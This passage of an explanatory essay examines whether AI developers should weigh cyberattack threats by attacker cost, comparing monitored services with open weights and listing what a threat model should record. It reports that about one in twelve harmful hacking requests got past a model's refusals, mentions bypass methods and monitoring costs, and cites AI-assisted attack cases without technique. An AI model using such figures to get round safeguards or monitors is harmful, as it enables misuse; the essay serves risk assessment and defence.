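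Estimates of attackers' costs are also poor. Published figures for one attempt on the same simulated network ranged from about $425 to $12,500, and real criminals don't publish what they spend. SaferAI's team warns against relying on its own numbers for this reason. Still, a developer that leaves cost out of its threat model treats a $50 attack and a $50,000 attack as equally likely. Giving a range is more honest, and sometimes a range is enough to show whether an attack is profitable. For example, an attack that brings in $200 and costs between $1,000 and $30,000 would lose money today even at the lowest estimate.

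Tests on small budgets can also lead an evaluator to discount the same danger twice. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of attempts at $10 each, so each success costs $500 on average. At $50 per attempt, it succeeds 40% of the time, and each success costs $125. An evaluator who sees only the $10 test will underestimate the model's capability and overestimate the cost of each success. SaferAI's models can contain the same error, because an AI's score on Cybench depends partly on its budget.

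For this reason, OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. In 2024, Anthropic replaced a rule about using 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities with a more general requirement to match the effort attackers would make. A supporter of weighting threats by cost could accept all of this and ask evaluators to test at several budgets, up to the most the relevant attacker could afford.

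The most serious objection to counting cost is that some catastrophes need only one attacker, so a high price might deter almost everyone and still fail to prevent them. OpenAI's reasons for its Critical threshold include the danger that a single actor could hack military or industrial systems.

The number of people with access can matter even for catastrophic risks. In 2025, Anthropic decided that one of its security standards did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared method of bypassing the safeguards was more likely to lead to such use than theft by one of a few employees.

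How much a high price reduces risk depends on who can still pay it. Suppose 10,000 people want to cause a catastrophe. Ten are well funded and skilled, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of success. Each of the others has a one in a million chance. Each group has about a 1% chance of producing at least one success, so the total risk is about 2%. A price that only the ten can afford would exclude 99.9% of the people but only halve the risk.

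For this kind of harm, developers should apply safeguards even when an attack looks expensive. They can still use cost to decide which safeguards to build first.

### A monitored service or a download?

Suppose a developer has a model that can carry out an attack worth $5,000 to a criminal. Each successful attack costs $50,000 in computing and human work, and this cost falls tenfold a year. The developer has to decide whether to sell access through a monitored service or publish the weights.

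| Time | Cost per success | If the model is a service | If the weights are public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At release | $50,000 | Criminals would lose $45,000 | Criminals would lose $45,000 |
| After one year | $5,000 | Criminals break even, and the developer can restrict access | Criminals break even, and the developer can't recall the copies |
| After two years | $500 | Criminals who still have access gain $4,500 | Anyone with a copy gains $4,500 |

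Evidence at release that a capability is expensive to use can justify offering the model as a service, provided the developer watches for attackers who don't need a profit and rechecks the cost well before a year has passed. Publishing the weights can't be justified on the same evidence, because the developer would have to be confident that the cost would stay high for as long as anyone kept a copy.

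The difference is even greater if the cost estimate is wrong. If criminals can actually run the attack for $5,000 at release, a developer that hosts the model may notice the misuse and close the accounts. A developer that has published the weights may not find out, and couldn't do anything about it if it did. OpenAI says that a decision to release weights can make earlier assessments of a model out of date, and that testers should then allow for attackers who retrain the model.

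A developer that wants to publish has two good replies. First, the cost of running a particular model may fall more slowly than assumed in the table, because newer models account for part of the overall fall in cost. Second, if another open-weight model will match this one in five months anyway, publishing now only brings the danger forward by five months.

Both companies leave some room for that second argument. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system with weaker safeguards. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic requires approval from its board and an independent trust when this kind of reasoning plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. But these conditions apply to a danger that already exists, while a model expected in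 five months may arrive late or be weaker than expected.

A service has weaknesses too. Closing a criminal's account doesn't take back an exploit they have already used the service to write, and someone may steal the model's weights. In OpenAI's tests of ways around its safeguards, Astra itself refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests, so about one in twelve got past this layer of protection. OpenAI adds filters and monitoring for that reason.

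Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI estimated that its internal monitoring used about 20% as much compute as the work it checked. At that rate, a developer would spend $20 on monitoring for every $100 of compute its customers used, though the cost for a public service could be quite different.

OpenAI released Astra as a service on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI justified the release by citing its safeguards and didn't argue that attacks would be too expensive. Citing safeguards was the sounder argument because they can also stop an attacker who doesn't care about the price.

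### What to write down

A threat model that counts cost should record who the attacker is, how much they can spend, the cost per success, the hours of human work, the date of the evidence and what would change the estimate. The table lists these for two cases from 2026: the Cairn campaign against shopping sites and the Chrome exploit that a Hacktron researcher produced with Claude.

| Entry | Cairn campaign | Hacktron's exploit |
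| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker | A criminal who can choose among many victims | A researcher who knows this kind of flaw |
| Budget | About $5,000 in tokens | At least $2,283 in computing |
| Cost per success | About $50 in tokens, for access only | $2,283 in computing, based on one success |
| Human hours | Unknown; 200 if each site took ten minutes | About 20 |
| Date | September and October 2026 | Spring 2026 |
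| What would change the estimate | Evidence of the operator's hours, or of income from the access | A better model or a simpler method |

The entry for cost per success must include a definition of success, which for Cairn means only getting into a site. Unknown values should be marked as unknown in the record. If someone leaves out the unknown hours, a later reader may mistake $50 for the full cost.

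The date of a cost estimate matters because the one for Hacktron's exploit was obsolete within a few months. After Anthropic's $20 session produced a comparable exploit, anyone still using the spring figure would have overestimated the computing cost about a hundredfold.

The last entry lists events that should prompt another review, such as the release of a stronger open-weight model or a free harness, or a report of a real attack. Regular reviews are still necessary, because prices can fall without any such event. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If costs fall tenfold a year, they fall to about a third in six months, so an attack that now costs less than about three times what it would earn could become profitable before the next report.
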